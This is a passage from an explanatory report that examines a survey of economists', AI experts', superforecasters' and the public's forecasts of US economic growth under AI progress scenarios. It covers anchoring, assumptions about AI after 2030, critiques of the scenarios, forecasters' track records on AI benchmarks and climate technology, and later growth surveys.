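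The economists' other answers are also evidence against a very strong anchoring effect. They saw past data on labour force participation too, but still forecast a rate of 55% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, even though the yearly rate hasn't been below 60% since the 1960s. In the same scenario, they expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from about 1% in 2024 to 15% in 2050. For anchoring to have had a very strong effect on the growth forecasts, it would have to be much stronger for growth than for these outcomes. That is possible, because growth has kept returning to a similar rate for decades and the chart makes that rate look fixed.

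Respondents spent about eight hours on a questionnaire about AI, which may also have pushed their forecasts up by making AI's effects seem more important than they would to someone asked only about growth. This might partly explain why the economists' unconditional growth forecast for the late 2020s is half a percentage point higher than most official and private projections.

The error checks slightly lowered the growth forecasts. A respondent who expected explosive growth could receive an email suggesting a typing error, while one who expected 2.5% would not. Together, the queries, revisions and exclusions lowered the AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario from 5.4% to 5.3%, and the public's from 5.0% to 4.5%. The decline in the public's median came entirely from discarded answers, because only the other groups could revise theirs.

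### What happens to AI after 2030?

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves what AI could do by 2045–2049. One economist could assume that AI stops improving in 2031 and another that it keeps improving at the same speed for twenty years, and both would be following the instructions for the rapid scenario.

Bayesian Investor suspects that most participants imagined something like the first case, with rapid progress halting just before it would have required an unusual forecast. The answer from the economist who expected growth to fall back once AI was in wide use partly supports this. Bayesian Investor finds this return to normal implausible, because human-level AI would act like very fast population growth and remove the limit that a shortage of workers places on output, and that limit would not return once every firm had adopted AI.

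Bayesian Investor saw no sign that other participants had thought of growth in this way. The survey data suggest that a few had, since the economists with the highest growth forecasts also expected far more people to leave the labour force.

Bayesian Investor's LEAP forecast for 2030–2050 was growth of 32% a year, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. Over twenty years, growth of 32% would make the economy about 260 times as large, 11% would make it eight times as large, and the economists' 2.5% would make it 1.6 times as large. Bayesian Investor thinks that many of the forecasts in the study will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten, and expects growth to keep accelerating, so an answer for 2045–2049 alone would have been higher.

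One superforecaster's dissent doesn't show that the other 37 were wrong. It matters more that Bayesian Investor took the moderate and rapid scenarios to lead to much the same 2040s, while conceding that the researchers probably didn't intend this. If respondents can make such different assumptions about the years after 2030, their forecasts for the late 2040s combine views about the economy with unstated views about AI.

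The missing forecasts for 2030–2044 make this worse. Suppose an economist expects growth of 3.3% a year until 2030, 10% a year in the 2030s, and 3.5% a year after that. The economist's answers would match the medians exactly, but American GDP would reach about $101 trillion in 2050, almost twice the $54.7 trillion that Karger and colleagues calculate for the rapid scenario.

This problem could explain much of the gap in the late 2040s, though the published results don't show how much. It can't explain the gap before 2030, because the state of AI in 2040 is irrelevant to a forecast for 2025–2029. For those years the economists expected 3.3% annual growth in the rapid scenario, while Jack Clark's figure of $44 trillion for 2030 would need growth of nearly 10% a year over much of the same period.

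Respondents may also have found it hard to put a number on an extreme outcome. The economist who entered 20% growth as the best case for 2050 called it material utopia and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. Bayesian Investor objects that factories can expand output by well over 20% a year, and that the main limit on growth could be how fast robots can be built. The economist, at least, seems to have used 20% to mean "extremely fast", so the highest forecasts are better evidence that people saw a chance of a boom than of how large they thought it would be.

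### Were the scenarios too optimistic?

Thinking Aides' blog post *Groupthink*, which a linguist drafted with help from Claude, praises the study's transparency but makes the opposite criticism of its scenarios, arguing that all three are too optimistic. AI that can review research literature as well as a graduate student by 2030 seemed to the linguist more like moderate than slow progress.

If that were right, people who expected AI to stall would have had to choose "slow", because no scenario matched their view. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts would also understate what AI adds to growth, because even the slow scenario would include a good deal of AI. But AI now looks unlikely to stall below that level. In September 2026 Moll and Imas, who doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth, wrote that the explosion in capabilities was already happening.

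Thinking Aides also objects that the questions were too difficult. Respondents had to predict both what AI would be able to do and how an imaginary panel of experts would judge it, and members of the public did this for much less money than the economists. The post argues that discarding incoherent answers therefore selects for people who understand statistics. This is a good reason to distrust the medians for members of the public, because the researchers discarded so many of their answers. It matters much less for economists, who regularly work with annual growth rates and probabilities and had a chance to correct their mistakes.

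The post distinguishes general drags on growth, such as trade wars and ageing, from a shortage of chips, which limits how much firms can use AI. It argues that a general drag should lower growth forecasts for both the slow and rapid scenarios, so it can't explain why the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s differ by only 1.5 points between them.

### How accurate have these groups been?

Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual results.

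| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have gotten all four forecasts wrong, so the four errors aren't independent.

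By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. These technologies depend on building and running expensive equipment, whereas the AI benchmarks measured what software could do in a test. The contrast fits the economists' argument that capabilities can advance much faster than their use in the physical economy, although a handful of questions can't establish a general rule.

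Suppose the superforecasters still underestimate AI progress, and the right probability for the rapid scenario is 50% instead of 12.6%. Weighting their growth forecasts for the late 2040s by the new probabilities raises the average from about 2.6% to 3.2%. A probability of 100% would raise it only to 4.0%. Their poor record on AI is therefore a reason to revise their growth forecasts upwards, but by less than 1.5 percentage points unless they also misjudged the economic effects of rapid progress.

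Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These results give some support for staying close to past growth rates, although the discussion of anchoring treated doing so as a possible error. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or events that rarely happen.

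Economists' forecasts of long-run growth are harder to judge. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, so an economist who always predicted more of the same would have been roughly right for most of that time. But that record wouldn't show whether the economist could foresee an acceleration, because none occurred. Karger and colleagues chose economists based on their publications, citations and institutions rather than forecasting accuracy, so the sample has no track record like the superforecasters'.

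Respondents also forecast growth in GDP and labour productivity from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026, and the annual revenue of the largest AI company at the end of 2026. Comparing these forecasts with the results will give the first evidence of which groups understood the present boom best. It may not show who is right about 2050, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks.

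### Growth surveys since February 2026

The survey closed in February 2026, and its answers may be out of date. The closest thing to a repeat is LEAP's June and July round. Its median of 5% growth after rapid progress combines economists with other specialists, so it doesn't show whether economists have changed their minds.

Other polls of economists have covered AI or growth rates, but not both in enough detail. The *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, described by 冷眸, measured how many countries would benefit. The National Association for Business Economics surveyed 151 of its members in September. Its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) describes them as optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity, but does not estimate the size of the increase. They were also paying more attention to the financial risks of borrowing to build AI infrastructure, which could slow growth if the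 boom ended badly.

The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected the American economy to grow by 2.1–2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. Combined with growth of 2.1% in 2025, that makes an average of 2.1–2.3% for 2025–2029, a little below the 2.5% that Karger and colleagues found. Because a routine questionnaire about the whole economy, with no AI scenarios, produced nearly the same figure, the format of the Karger study is unlikely to be the main reason for its low unconditional forecast for the late 2020s.

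A less direct question produced a similar answer in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80% of the people in each group it surveyed expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. Someone with that view could still expect growth of 4%, or a boom that begins in 2031.
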